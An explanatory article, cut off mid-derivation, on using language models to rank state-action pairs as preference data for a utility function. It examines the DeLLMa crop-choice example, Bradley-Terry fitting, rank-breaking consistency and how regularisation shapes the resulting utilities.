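# Using language models to rank actions and states as preference data for a utility function

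## What is utility elicitation, and why let a language model do the comparing?

Utility elicitation means asking a person questions to work out, in numbers, how good each possible outcome of a decision would be for them. Decision analysts usually do this in an interview in which the person compares outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, and the analyst finds numbers that fit the answers. In a newer approach, a language model is given a sentence or two about the person's goals and ranks the outcomes on their behalf, and a statistical model turns the rankings into numbers. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind and tests it on the problem of which crop a farmer should plant.

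### A farmer with ten acres

The farmer lives in California, has ten acres and must decide which fruit to plant next year. For simplicity, suppose she has two possible actions, planting avocados or planting grapes. She does not know what the weather, prices and yields will be. A state is one way all these unknowns could turn out together, such as a drought with rising avocado prices. An action taken in a particular state makes a state-action pair, such as "ten acres of avocados, in a drought, with avocado prices rising". The action and the state together determine the outcome for her. A utility function gives every state-action pair a number that measures how good that outcome is, with higher numbers for the pairs she prefers.

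She has to plant before she learns the state, so she needs some way of adding up how an action fares across all of them. The standard rule takes the average utility of the action over the states, weighted by how probable each state is:

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) · U(s, a)

Here a is an action, s runs over the states, p(s) is the probability of a state given what she knows now, and U(s, a) is the utility of the pair. Decision theorists call the result the expected utility of the action, and their advice is to choose the action for which it is highest. With two states and some invented utilities the sum looks like this:

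| | Drought, avocado prices rise (probability 0.2) | Mild year, steady prices (probability 0.8) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocados | 100 | 50 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 |
| Grapes | 40 | 60 | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 56 |

On these numbers she should plant avocados.

### Why the order of outcomes is not enough

Suppose an interviewer had learned only how the farmer ranks the four outcomes, from best to worst: avocados in the drought, grapes in a mild year, avocados in a mild year, grapes in the drought. The numbers in the table fit that ranking, and they still fit it if the 100 is lowered to 70. But the expected utility of avocados then falls from 60 to 54, below the 56 for grapes, so the advice changes from avocados to grapes even though her preferences haven't changed.

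Ordinal utilities are numbers that record only the order of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* concludes that comparing averages of ordinal utilities makes no sense. Such comparisons require cardinal utilities, which also record how large the gaps between outcomes are.

Gambles are the usual way to measure the gaps. We offer the farmer a choice between the grape harvest of a mild year for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes in the table. We then raise the chance of the best outcome until she has no preference between the two offers. If that happens at one third, the value of mild-year grapes is a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best. With the worst at 40 and the best at 100, that is 60, as in the table. A more cautious farmer might prefer the certain harvest until the chance reached two thirds. If her worst outcome is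 also worth 40 and her mild-year grapes 60, her best outcome must be worth 70. The two farmers rank the four outcomes identically, but if both also value mild-year avocados at 50, the first should plant avocados and the second grapes.

This method assumes that people value a gamble at its expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason for this assumption in 1944, with a theorem that starts from preferences alone. The theorem requires preferences over a very large collection of gambles, including gambles whose prizes are further gambles, and these preferences must meet four conditions. Completeness means that for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity means that whenever B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and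 C is exactly as good as B. The farmer's one third was such a mixture. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them.

The theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents her as choosing the gamble with the highest expected utility. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Utilities therefore can't be compared across people, so a 60 for one farmer can't be compared with a 60 for her neighbour.

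People break the independence condition, and not only through carelessness. *Utility Assessment Methods*, a working paper by the decision analyst Peter Farquhar (1982), describes an experiment by Amos Tversky. Many people preferred $45 for certain to a 50% chance of $100. The same people preferred a 5% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $45, which is the same choice with each chance of winning divided by ten. No utility function fits both answers. If $0 has utility zero, the first answer requires U($45) to be more than half of U($100), and the second requires it to be less than half. When Tversky pointed out the conflict, most respondents were mildly embarrassed, but very few changed their choices.

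Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also assumes gambles with known odds, like lottery tickets, but the farmer has no known odds for next year's weather. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a richer set of conditions on preferences yields both a utility function and a set of personal probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The formula above keeps the same form in his theory, with the farmer's own beliefs as p(s). In DeLLMa, the language model also supplies these probabilities, through a separate forecast.

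### How analysts question people

Farquhar (1984), in *State of the Art*, surveyed some two dozen ways of eliciting a utility function, about half of them new at the time. The simplest approach is direct rating, where a person gives each outcome a number, say from 0 to 100. It is quick, but the numbers tend not to match the person's choices. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, a paper on medical decisions, notes systematic inconsistencies between the utilities people state and those analysts infer from their choices.

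Most of the methods in Farquhar's working paper rest on choices between gambles. The analyst sets a sure outcome against a gamble with two prizes and asks the person to supply one missing element, which can be which of the two they prefer, the chance of winning, one of the prizes, or the sure outcome. Suppose the farmer cares only about money and could take in anywhere from $0 to $100,000 next year. The analyst asks what certain sum would be as good to her as an even chance of $0 or $100,000. She says $35,000, which has utility one half if $0 has utility zero and $100,000 has utility one. She then values an even chance of $0 or $35,000 at $15,000 (utility one quarter), and an even chance of $35,000 or $100,000 at $62,000 (three quarters). To check these answers, the analyst asks about an even chance of $15,000 or $62,000. She should say $35,000 again. If she doesn't, some of her earlier answers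 need another look.

This method takes four questions for a curve with five points, but people seldom know their exact point of indifference, so analysts often have to adjust each offer repeatedly to find it. Each answer is also used in the next question, so errors carry over. The answers also depend on how the questions are asked. The lowest price at which someone would sell a gamble generally differs from the highest price they would pay for it, and people tend to seem more willing to take risks when asked for a guaranteed sum than when asked for a probability.

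Farquhar's main remedy from the behavioural research is to use more than one method on the same person, which lengthens the interview. Another is to have the person compare two gambles, so that neither option is attractive just because it is certain. Melvin Novick and his colleagues tried a version of this and found it hard even for experienced subjects. Farquhar quotes them as writing that "fatigue and boredom are definite problems".

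Pairwise comparison is easier for the person at each step, because she only has to pick the better of two outcomes, without considering a gamble or naming a number. But there can be a huge number of pairs. For the avocado-and-grape problem, the prompt in Liu and colleagues' slides for the machine learning conference ICLR lists sixteen unknowns and asks for three likely values of each, which makes 3¹⁶ states, or about 43 million. Even a sample of 64 states, each paired with both fruits, yields 128 state-action pairs and 8,128 possible comparisons. An interviewer who chose questions well could skip most of these and still ask more than the farmer is willing to answer.

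### The substitution

Liu and colleagues have a language model make the comparisons in the farmer's place. The model receives her goal, the list of fruits and some background on the market, and it ranks small batches of state-action pairs from most to least preferable. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons, then fits a utility to each state-action pair. The farmer writes a sentence instead of sitting through an interview, and the whole procedure, including the forecast, cost between $0.09 and $0.37 per decision in one of their comparisons. She can also inspect the utilities to see which imagined futures drove the advice.

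The model takes over more than the farmer's part in the interview. In the classical method, someone else estimates from yields and prices how much money each fruit would bring in each state, and the farmer is the authority only on how much she values that money. A model that ranks "avocados in a drought with rising prices" above "grapes in a mild year" does both jobs in one step. When the goal is simply to earn as much as possible, the ranking is almost entirely an estimate of which pair earns more. It is still used as preference data in the statistics, but unlike a person's own preference, it can be factually wrong.

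### Wants, stated goal and judgement

Every ranking therefore depends on what the farmer wants, the goal as she has stated it in the prompt, and the model's judgement of which outcomes serve that goal. These three do not always match.

The farmer problem shows how easily the first two can differ. The farmer wants to maximise her revenue in the paper's main illustration, but her profit in the prompt on Liu and colleagues' slides. The right answer is judged by the following year's price multiplied by yield, which is revenue. The difference may matter here. The prompt gives avocados a yield of 2.87 tons an acre at $2,430 a ton, and grapes 6.92 tons at $908. Ten acres would then bring in about $69,700 from avocados and $62,800 from grapes. If avocados cost over $691 an acre more to grow than grapes do, grapes are more profitable despite bringing in less revenue, and the prompt contains no costs.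 A real farmer may also want things that neither word covers, such as avoiding a crop that depends on scarce water.

The same slides include an example of a model misjudging how to meet a stated goal. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to choose directly, without the ranking procedure, it recommended grapes, partly because it reasoned that their much higher yield made them more profitable per acre despite the lower price. The prompt gives no costs, and by its figures grapes bring in about $6,280 an acre and avocados about $6,970, so the arithmetic contradicts that claim. Avocados were also the right answer by the following year's figures. The farmer's goal was clear enough that rewording it would not have fixed the mistake.

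A model's judgement can also depart from the goal stated in the prompt but better match what the person wants. Suppose the prompt mentions only profit, but the model ranks a high-earning crop low because it needs a ruinous amount of water. That is an error under the stated goal, but the farmer might be grateful for it. The same ranking could therefore fail a test against recorded revenue and pass one against the farmer's own choices.

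Attitude to risk is the hardest preference to express in the goal sentence. The two farmers ranked the four outcomes alike and differed only over gambles. Both could write "I would like to maximise my profit" and approve the model's entire ranking, even though one should plant avocados and the other grapes.

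## How is the model prompted to rank a minibatch?

Before it ranks anything, the model forecasts the unknowns from the goal sentence, the list of actions and the background text, which Liu and colleagues call the context. An ordinary program then turns the forecast into state-action pairs and splits them into small groups, or minibatches. The model ranks each minibatch in a single call.

### From a market report to a forecast

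For the fruit problem, the context comes from the US Department of Agriculture's September 2021 report on the fruit and nut market. Liu and colleagues had each language model they tested condense the 8,721-word report to about 700 words, then checked the summaries for factual errors and added each fruit's average price and yield in California.

Next, the model names unknown factors that could affect the goal. GPT-4 drew five from the report: the weather, supply chains, demand, pests and diseases, and consumer tastes. Of these, the forecast includes only the weather and supply chains. Its other fourteen factors are the changes in price and yield for each of the seven fruits in the dataset, so it can reflect a pest outbreak only through a fruit's price or yield.

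The model gives each factor three possible values and describes how likely each one is, using one of six phrases from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program scores the phrases from 6 down to 1 and divides each score by the total for its factor. The paper leaves out these scores, but the slides by Liu and colleagues show the two ends of the scale. With even steps in between, part of GPT-4's forecast becomes:

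| Factor | Value | GPT-4's phrase | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Continued drought | very likely | 6 | 6/12 = 50% |
| | Mild improvement | somewhat likely | 4 | 4/12 = 33% |
| | Significant improvement | unlikely | 2 | 2/12 = 17% |
| Avocado price | Increase | likely | 5 | 5/11 = 45% |
| | No change | somewhat likely | 4 | 4/11 = 36% |
| | Decrease | unlikely | 2 | 2/11 = 18% |

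This conversion is crude. A "very likely" drought gets a probability of one half. When a factor has three values, each value's probability must fall between 1/13 (about 8%) and 6/8 (75%). A frost that occurs once in a century would therefore appear, on average, in at least one of every thirteen sampled states, if the model listed it at all.

DeLLMa calculates the probability of a state by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, which treats the factors as independent. Liu and colleagues chose this for simplicity, and it means the model supplies 48 phrases instead of a probability for each of 43 million states. But under this assumption, a drought doesn't make a poor harvest more likely, and a poor harvest doesn't make a higher price more likely. GPT-4 rated a fall in avocado yields "likely" and a rise "unlikely", so the forecast gives avocados an 8% chance of falling in both price and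 yield, and another 8% chance of rising in both. If small harvests tend to raise prices, both figures are too high, and the forecast overstates the chances of an avocado grower's worst and best outcomes.

Liu and colleagues also checked the forecasts against what had actually happened to each factor. They computed the expected calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecasts come true. GPT-4 scored 0.062, Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 0.064 and Anthropic's Claude 3 scored 0.142, where lower is better. They describe this as reasonable calibration, but they also scored the same forecasts against randomly chosen answers. GPT-4's average error was 0.135, with a standard deviation of 0.092, so its score against the real outcomes is less than one standard deviation better than chance. Claude 3's average against random answers was 0.157, barely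 worse than its real score. These results are weak evidence that the forecasts contain much information.

### Sampling states and pairing them with every fruit

The program draws a state by picking one value for each factor, using the probabilities in the forecast. Likely values come up more often, so the sample already reflects the probabilities p(s) in the expected utility formula. Once every pair has a utility, DeLLMa can take a plain average over the n sampled states:

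EU(a) ≈ (1/n) · Σₛ U(s, a)

The program then pairs every sampled state with every action. With 16 states and four fruits, this crossed sampling gives 64 state-action pairs. In a simpler version of DeLLMa, states are sampled separately for each fruit. If the avocado sample happened to include ten droughts and the grape sample only five, grapes might look better by chance. Crossed sampling avoids this by pairing every fruit with the same states.

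How much this helps depends on whether the fruits do well in the same years. If σ_A² and σ_G² are the variances of the utilities of avocados and grapes across states, then with shared states

variance of the estimated difference = (σ_A² + σ_G² − 2·Cov(A, G)) / n

With separate draws, the covariance term disappears. The covariance is large and positive if a drought ruins both crops and a mild year suits both, but close to zero if how each crop does depends mostly on its own price and yield, which are independent in this forecast. In a two-fruit problem, four of the six factors concern only one fruit, so the benefit could be modest. Liu and colleagues did not test crossed sampling separately, because their simpler version also drops the overlapping minibatches.

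### Minibatches and their cost

The program shuffles the pairs and splits them into minibatches, which hold 32 pairs in the main experiments. Consecutive minibatches overlap by 25% in the fruit problem and by 50% in a second test problem, about which stock to buy. Without overlap, no comparison would link pairs in different minibatches, so there would be no way to tell whether the best pair in one was better than the best pair in another.

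With 25% overlap, each minibatch starts 24 places after the one before. The 64 pairs therefore make three minibatches, covering pairs 1 to 32, 25 to 56 and 49 to 64, which matches the three model calls reported in the paper. With 64 states instead of 16, there are 256 pairs and the same count gives eleven calls, but the paper reports ten. Leaving out the last minibatch, which has 16 pairs in both cases, would give ten calls for 256 pairs but only two for 64, so neither always keeping it nor always leaving it out produces both reported numbers.

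The lengths of the prompts suggest that eleven is correct. Liu and colleagues give these figures for problems with four fruits:

| Method | Pairs sent, counting repeats | Calls reported | Length reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no ranking | 0 | 1 | 495 |
| One batch of 50 pairs | 50 | 1 | 2,629 |
| 16 states per fruit | 80 | 3 | 5,181 |
| 64 states per fruit | 336 (in eleven calls) | 10 | 20,639 |

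If every ranking prompt has a fixed part plus a constant length per pair, the second and third rows imply a fixed part of about 696 and about 39 per pair. Eleven calls would then total 20,646, within 7 of the reported length, while ten would total about 19,330, so the figure of ten is probably a mistake.

The paper's table labels these lengths as tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), but its caption calls them word counts. The caption is more plausible, since the paper's sample prompt for only two fruits has over 400 words. The token counts would be somewhat higher.

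DeLLMa cost $0.09 to $0.37, while a single direct question to o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, cost $0.21. OpenAI's discount for batches of requests would halve DeLLMa's cost. More overlap between minibatches raises the cost at an increasing rate. For 256 pairs, DeLLMa needs 8 calls with no overlap, 11 at 25%, 16 at 50% and 32 at 75%.

### Inside the ranking prompt

The prompt has six parts, in this order:

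1. The context, with the market summary and each fruit's average price and yield.
2. The goal, to maximise profit on ten acres.
3. The actions, such as ten acres of apples or ten acres of avocados.
4. The forecast, with the phrase that the model attached to each value.
5. The numbered state-action pairs.
6. Instructions for the reply, which is a JSON object, a standard text format with named fields. The fields are a decision, a ranking of all the pairs from most to least preferred, and an explanation.

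The paper's sample prompt concerns apples and avocados. These are its first two pairs:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Apples, ten acres | Avocados, ten acres |
| Climate | Continued drought | Significant improvement |
| Supply chain | Minor disruptions | Moderate disruptions |
| Apple price | No change | Decrease |
| Apple yield | No change | Decrease |
| Avocado price | Increase | Decrease |
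| Avocado yield | Decrease | Decrease |

Pair 2 shows what independence can produce: the climate improves significantly, yet both crops yield less and both prices fall.

To rank these two pairs by revenue, the model has to combine the table with the averages in the context. At the average price and yield, ten acres bring in $46,360 for apples and about $69,700 for avocados. Pair 1 leaves the price and yield of apples unchanged, while pair 2 lowers both for avocados. Avocados still earn more if their price and yield each fall by 10%, but less than apples if each falls by 20%. The prompt gives only the word "decrease", so the ranking depends on the model's guess about the size of the fall.

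Pair 1 also describes what happens to avocados, which makes no difference to a farmer who has planted only apples. GPT-4 sometimes used such details anyway. In one minibatch, it ranked a pear harvest first and explained this partly by saying that lemons would do badly in the same state. That would be a reason to choose pears over lemons, but it doesn't make the pear harvest worth more than the same harvest in a good year for lemons.

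Including the forecast in the prompt also risks counting an outcome's probability twice. An outcome's utility shouldn't depend on how likely it is, because the sampling already accounts for that. A year of record avocado prices should rank high even if it is improbable. But in a problem with apples and grapefruit, GPT-4 justified its top-ranked pair partly by noting that continued drought was "very likely" and moderate supply disruptions "likely". If the model ranks good outcomes lower because they are improbable, their improbability counts against them in both the ranking and the sampling. Leaving the likelihood phrases out of the ranking prompt would remove this source of error, and the pairs would still describe each state in full.

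The reply format has problems too. The decision field is for the state-action pair that the model recommends the farmer "take", although she can choose avocados but not the weather. This does little harm, since the utilities come from the ranking. The order of the fields may matter more. GPT-4 writes its reply from beginning to end, so the ranking is already fixed when it starts the explanation, which can justify the ranking but can't improve it. Putting the explanation first would let the model work through prices and yields before ordering the pairs.

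In its reply to one minibatch of 32 pairs, GPT-4 recommends pair 18. It ranks every pair once, starting with 18, 30, 4, 28, 31 and ending with 29, 25, 1, 2. Pair 18 is an avocado harvest during a continued drought, with moderate supply disruptions and rising avocado prices and yields. This is a sensible top choice for someone who wants to earn as much as possible from avocados.

The prompt for the stock problem seems less carefully written. It still describes the forecast as relevant to "planting decisions", and it gives the number of state variables as 20, although each printed pair lists 15.

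### Other ways to ask

Much of what researchers know about ranking with language models comes from search engines, where the model orders documents by how well they answer a query. *Beyond Reproducibility*, by Podolak, Janićijević and colleagues (2025), reproduces the main kinds of prompt. With a pointwise prompt, the model judges whether a single document answers the query. With a pairwise prompt, it picks the more relevant of two documents. With a listwise prompt, it orders a whole list, and with a setwise prompt, it picks only the best document in a small group.

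Each of these could work for state-action pairs. For the 64 pairs in the example above, they compare as follows:

| Way of asking | Calls | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking, in DeLLMa's minibatches | 3 | 1,112 comparisons, covering 1,056 of the 2,016 possible ones |
| Best item only, in the same minibatches | 3 | 77 comparisons |
| Two items at a time | 2,016 | All 2,016 comparisons |
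| One numerical score at a time | 64 | 64 scores |

Asking about two items at a time requires by far the most text. If each call repeated the 495 words of context, goal and actions, the 2,016 calls would take about a million words, not counting the descriptions of the pairs. Three ranking calls take about 5,200 words. A sorting algorithm can reduce the number of calls to a few hundred by skipping comparisons that follow from earlier answers, but this relies on the answers being consistent. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the final order depends on which pairs the algorithm asked about.

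A full ranking of 32 items gives 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 comparisons per call, whereas picking only the best item gives 31. The 496 are not separate pieces of evidence, because the 31 comparisons between neighbours in the list determine the rest. Even so, *BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) cites a result by Ren and colleagues that learning from full rankings of k items takes fewer calls than learning from winners alone, by a factor of about k log k.

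Agrawal and colleagues explain the advantage of ranking items in groups with a puzzle about finding the fastest three of 25 horses, racing five at a time, without a stopwatch. Seven races are enough because each race orders five horses, and if A beat B and B beat C, then A and C need not race each other. Their method uses the same reasoning to rank items with a language model, choosing each new group from items whose order is still unclear. Across 14 document collections and five models, it matched the quality of pairwise ranking almost exactly with a seventh of the tokens. DeLLMa fixes all its minibatches in advance, which is less efficient but lets all the calls run at once.

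Papers disagree somewhat about whether general-purpose models can rank lists well. *ListK* (2026), a paper on sorting database entries by meaning, calls them poor at it and favours smaller models trained for the purpose. *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) describes list rankings as effective but unstable and sensitive to input order. The results from *BlitzRank* are more encouraging, but they too concern real documents. Ranking 32 imagined harvests, which differ in several factors at once and have no stated revenue, is plausibly harder.

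Search also requires less of a ranking than utility elicitation does. Someone using a search engine needs only the few best results, so a method can stop once it has found them. The farmer needs a utility for every sampled state, including the bad ones, because they all enter the average. In her table, avocados in a drought came first, but her decision also depended on how avocados and grapes compared in a mild year. A prompt for only the best item might never reveal how they compared. Liu and colleagues tested a version of DeLLMa that uses only the top item, since a model may be unable to order poor outcomes accurately. But they took that item from the same full rankings, so the test doesn't show how well a model would do if asked only for the best item.

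The evidence so far favours asking the model for comparisons over numerical scores, although scores seem to record how large the gaps are as well as the order. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports a test by Raina and Gales, who had ChatGPT-3.5 judge the difficulty of 658 reading-comprehension questions. They measured agreement with the questions' known difficulty by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Comparing questions in pairs gave a correlation of 0.404, against 0.183 for rating them one at a time. Both are low, and the model is several generations old. *ListK* also describes the scores that models give without special training as often unreliable.

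Unlike the exam questions, the farmer's problem has a natural unit, which is dollars of revenue. Instead of rating each harvest from 0 to 100, the model could estimate its price and yield, and a program could multiply them. This would give the gaps between outcomes in dollars and avoid arithmetic mistakes like the one GPT-4 made with grapes. Liu and colleagues did not compare their rankings with such estimates. Rankings have a clearer advantage when the goal has no natural unit, such as when the farmer wants a good income while using little water and avoiding a ruinous year.

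## How do rankings become utilities, and what do the numbers mean?

An ordinary program turns the model's rankings into utilities. It splits each ranking into comparisons between two state-action pairs (imagined harvests, in the fruit problem), then looks for scores that would make those comparisons likely. A ranking contains only an order, so the sizes of the gaps between scores have to come from another source, and the choice of crop can depend on that source.

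### Splitting a ranking into comparisons

Liu and colleagues convert each ranking into pairwise comparisons in two ways. In Rank2Pairs, each harvest beats every harvest ranked below it. In One-vs-All, the top harvest beats all the others, and the program ignores the rest of the order. A ranking of 32 harvests gives 496 comparisons under Rank2Pairs and 31 under One-vs-All. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the general formula, m(2k − m − 1)/2, for the number of comparisons from the top m places in a ranking of k items. For these 32 harvests, m is 31 under Rank2Pairs and 1 under One-vs-All.

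One-vs-All discards so much of the ranking that many harvests get the same utility. When 64 harvests are split into three overlapping minibatches, at most three of them win a comparison. Two losers that appeared in the same minibatches have identical records, so they get identical scores. A loser can appear in the first, second or third minibatch alone, or in one of the two overlaps, so losers have five possible records. Adding the three winners gives at most eight different utilities. A fruit's average then depends mostly on whether it produced one of the winners. For 256 harvests in eleven minibatches, the limit is 32 different utilities.

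### Fitting the scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each harvest i a score sᵢ. The chance that one harvest beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. The likelihood of a set of scores is the product of these probabilities over all the comparisons:

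L(s) = ∏ P(winner beats loser)

The fitted scores maximize L. If there were only two harvests and one beat the other in three of four comparisons, the fitted gap between their scores would be ln 3, or about 1.1, because that gap gives the higher-scoring harvest a 75% chance of winning.

According to the instructions for the DeLLMa code, the program finds the scores with an algorithm called ILSR, short for iterative Luce spectral ranking. It is based on a result by Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, that the best-fitting scores describe the long-run behaviour of a random walk. Imagine a counter that jumps from harvest to harvest. It can only jump from a harvest to one that has beaten it, so it spends most of its time on harvests that win often, especially against other strong harvests. The share of time it spends on harvest i is that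 harvest's weight wᵢ, and the score is the logarithm of the weight. The counter jumps from j to i at this rate:

rate(j → i) = (number of times i beat j) / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

These rates depend on the weights, which the algorithm has yet to find. It therefore starts with equal weights, calculates how long the counter would spend on each harvest, uses those times as the new weights, and repeats until the weights stop changing. The counter then arrives at each harvest as often as it leaves. This happens exactly when each harvest has as many wins as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, which is also the condition for maximum likelihood.

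choix, an open-source Python library, includes a version of ILSR that gives up if the weights have not settled after 100 rounds. It also shifts the scores so that they average zero. The shift is harmless, because adding the same number to every score changes none of the differences.

### Why the fit needs overlap and regularisation

Overlap puts the minibatches on the same scale, because each of the eight harvests that two minibatches share has only one score. Without overlap, we could add 5 to every score in one minibatch and leave the likelihood unchanged.

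Overlap alone doesn't guarantee a unique best fit. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues) gives a condition that does, which is equivalent to an older one by Ford. The condition is that however we divide the harvests into two groups, some harvest in each group must have ranked above some harvest in the other at least once. A single ranking always fails this test because nothing ranks above the top harvest.

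The problem appears with just two harvests and one comparison. A utility gap of 3 gives the observed result a probability of 95%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. A larger gap always gives a higher probability, so no finite gap is best. In the random walk, the counter reaches the winner and never leaves.

Larger problems have the same difficulty. With 64 harvests, Rank2Pairs produces 1,112 comparisons, but only 56 of them repeat an earlier one, 28 in each overlap. The program can detect inconsistency in the model's rankings only through these repeats, because if the model orders the shared harvests the same way both times, none of the 1,112 comparisons conflict, even indirectly through a chain of other harvests.

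The usual solution is regularisation, which favours small gaps unless the data support larger ones. choix's *Notes on Regularization* describe a setting called alpha that controls its strength. In ILSR, the library adds alpha to every jump rate, so the counter can always leave the winner. The notes loosely compare this to having a prior belief about the result of each comparison. They recommend trying a value such as 0.0001 first. Some of the library's other algorithms penalise the squares of the scores instead.

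When the comparisons are unanimous, the size of the gaps also depends on regularisation. For two harvests and one comparison, the first round of ILSR gives the winner 1 + 1/(2·alpha) times the loser's weight, which is 5,001 times when alpha is 0.0001 and 51 times when alpha is 0.01. The model's answer is the same in both cases, so the difference doesn't reflect how much better the winning harvest is.

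### Do the conversions recover the right scores?

The likelihood treats the comparisons from a ranking as independent, although they all come from one list. Suppose a ranker has no preference among three harvests and orders them at random. Each of the six possible orders has a probability of 1/6, but the likelihood assigns it 1/8, the product of three independent 50% chances. The remaining 2/8 goes to two cycles (such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which cannot occur in a ranking. The discrepancy grows with the length of the list. A random order of 32 harvests contains as much information as about 118 coin flips, but the likelihood treats it as 496. This makes the data look more informative than they are, so regularisation has less influence.

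Overcounting does not necessarily bias the scores. Statisticians call splitting rankings "rank breaking", and they have worked out when it is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true scores as the number of rankings grows. They usually assume the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. In this model, the ranker picks the first item with a probability proportional to its weight, then picks the second from the remaining items in the same way, and so on.

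Both of DeLLMa's conversions, One-vs-All and Rank2Pairs, are consistent under Plackett-Luce. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) proved that a conversion is consistent under that model exactly when, for each position in the ranking, it compares the item there with all or none of the items below it. One-vs-All compares the top item with all the others, and Rank2Pairs compares every item with all those below it.

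A conversion that kept only comparisons between neighbours would break the rule. Suppose three harvests have weights of 4, 2 and 1. The first should beat the second twice as often as it loses. In rankings where the two are neighbours, it wins only 1.72 times as often as it loses. The third harvest separates them more often when the first is ahead, so the conversion discards too many of the first harvest's wins.

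The choice between DeLLMa's conversions matters more if the ranker's errors follow a different pattern. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia describe a ranker who perceives each item's utility with some random error and then sorts the items by perceived utility. Plackett-Luce is the special case in which the errors follow a lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution. Their theorems give these results for lists of three or more items:

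| Distribution of errors | Rank2Pairs | One-vs-All | Neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (Plackett-Luce) | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Gumbel, reversed | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Symmetric, such as the normal distribution | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

Rank2Pairs is therefore the safer choice when nobody knows how the ranker's errors behave. But in the second and third rows, it is consistent only if the fit uses that row's formula for the chance of winning, and Bradley-Terry's formula is the one for the first row. The theorems are about a method-of-moments estimator, which matches observed frequencies to predicted ones, while DeLLMa maximises a likelihood. This difference doesn't matter in the long run for the first row, because both methods rely on the same odds for each comparison.

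In simulations with 100 rankings of ten items, Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that estimates generally became more accurate as they used more of each ranking, from the top place alone towards the full order. The results were different for real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which they attributed mainly to Plackett-Luce being a poor description of people's taste in sushi. It may also be a poor description of how a language model ranks harvests.

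Consistency also requires many rankings of the same items. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) gives a bound for data that record only winners. It implies that about 150 rankings in which either of two harvests comes first are enough to be 95% sure that the estimated chance of one beating the other is less than ten percentage points too high. DeLLMa ranks most harvests once and a few twice.

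### One ranking, two right answers

The two farmers in the avocado-and-grape example ranked every outcome alike but needed different crops. A case with equal odds shows what the program does with such a ranking. Suppose the farmer is choosing between peaches and apples, and a mild spring and a late frost are equally likely. Peaches give her both the best harvest, in the mild spring, and the worst, in the frost. Apples come second in the mild spring and third in the frost. Two farmers who agree on this ranking could have these utilities:

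| | Peaches, mild | Apples, mild | Apples, frost | Peaches, frost | Average for peaches | Average for apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Second farmer | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 |

The first farmer should plant apples and the second should plant peaches.

Now suppose the program applies Rank2Pairs to the ranking they share, which gives six comparisons, and fits the scores with a penalty on their squares. It looks for the scores that maximise

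Σ ln P(winner beats loser) − (λ/2) · Σ sᵢ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If we swap the first score with the last, swap the second with the third, and reverse all four signs, this expression doesn't change. Since it has only one maximum, the best scores must also stay the same under the swap. They must therefore have the form s, t, −t, −s, where s is greater than t and both are positive. With λ = 0.1, they are 2.29, 0.71, −0.71 and −2.29.

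Peaches have the scores s and −s, and apples have t and −t. Both pairs average zero, so peaches and apples tie however strong the penalty is. Repeating the call doesn't help if the model gives the same ranking each time, because the scores move further apart but stay symmetric around zero.

Another form of regularisation breaks the tie. The alpha parameter in choix's ILSR restrains high scores more strongly than low ones, so it leaves a wider gap at the bottom of the ranking than at the top. With alpha at 0.01 and the weights scaled to average 1, the four scores are about 3.81, 1.56, −1.05 and −4.32. Peaches then average about a quarter of a point below zero and apples about a quarter of a point above, so the advice is to plant apples, but only because of how the regularisation works.

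### Softmax and the attitude to risk

The instructions for the DeLLMa code describe a further step, which the paper's account of the method leaves out. After fitting the scores, the program passes them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1:

Uᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the softmax favours high scores. It is separate from the language model's own temperature setting, which controls how random the model's answers are. The user can apply the softmax to all the state-action pairs together (the "full" option) or to each action's pairs separately (the "action" option).

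With the full option and the symmetric scores, the averages for the two fruits are proportional to

peaches: e^(s/T) + e^(−s/T) = 2·cosh(s/T)

apples: e^(t/T) + e^(−t/T) = 2·cosh(t/T)

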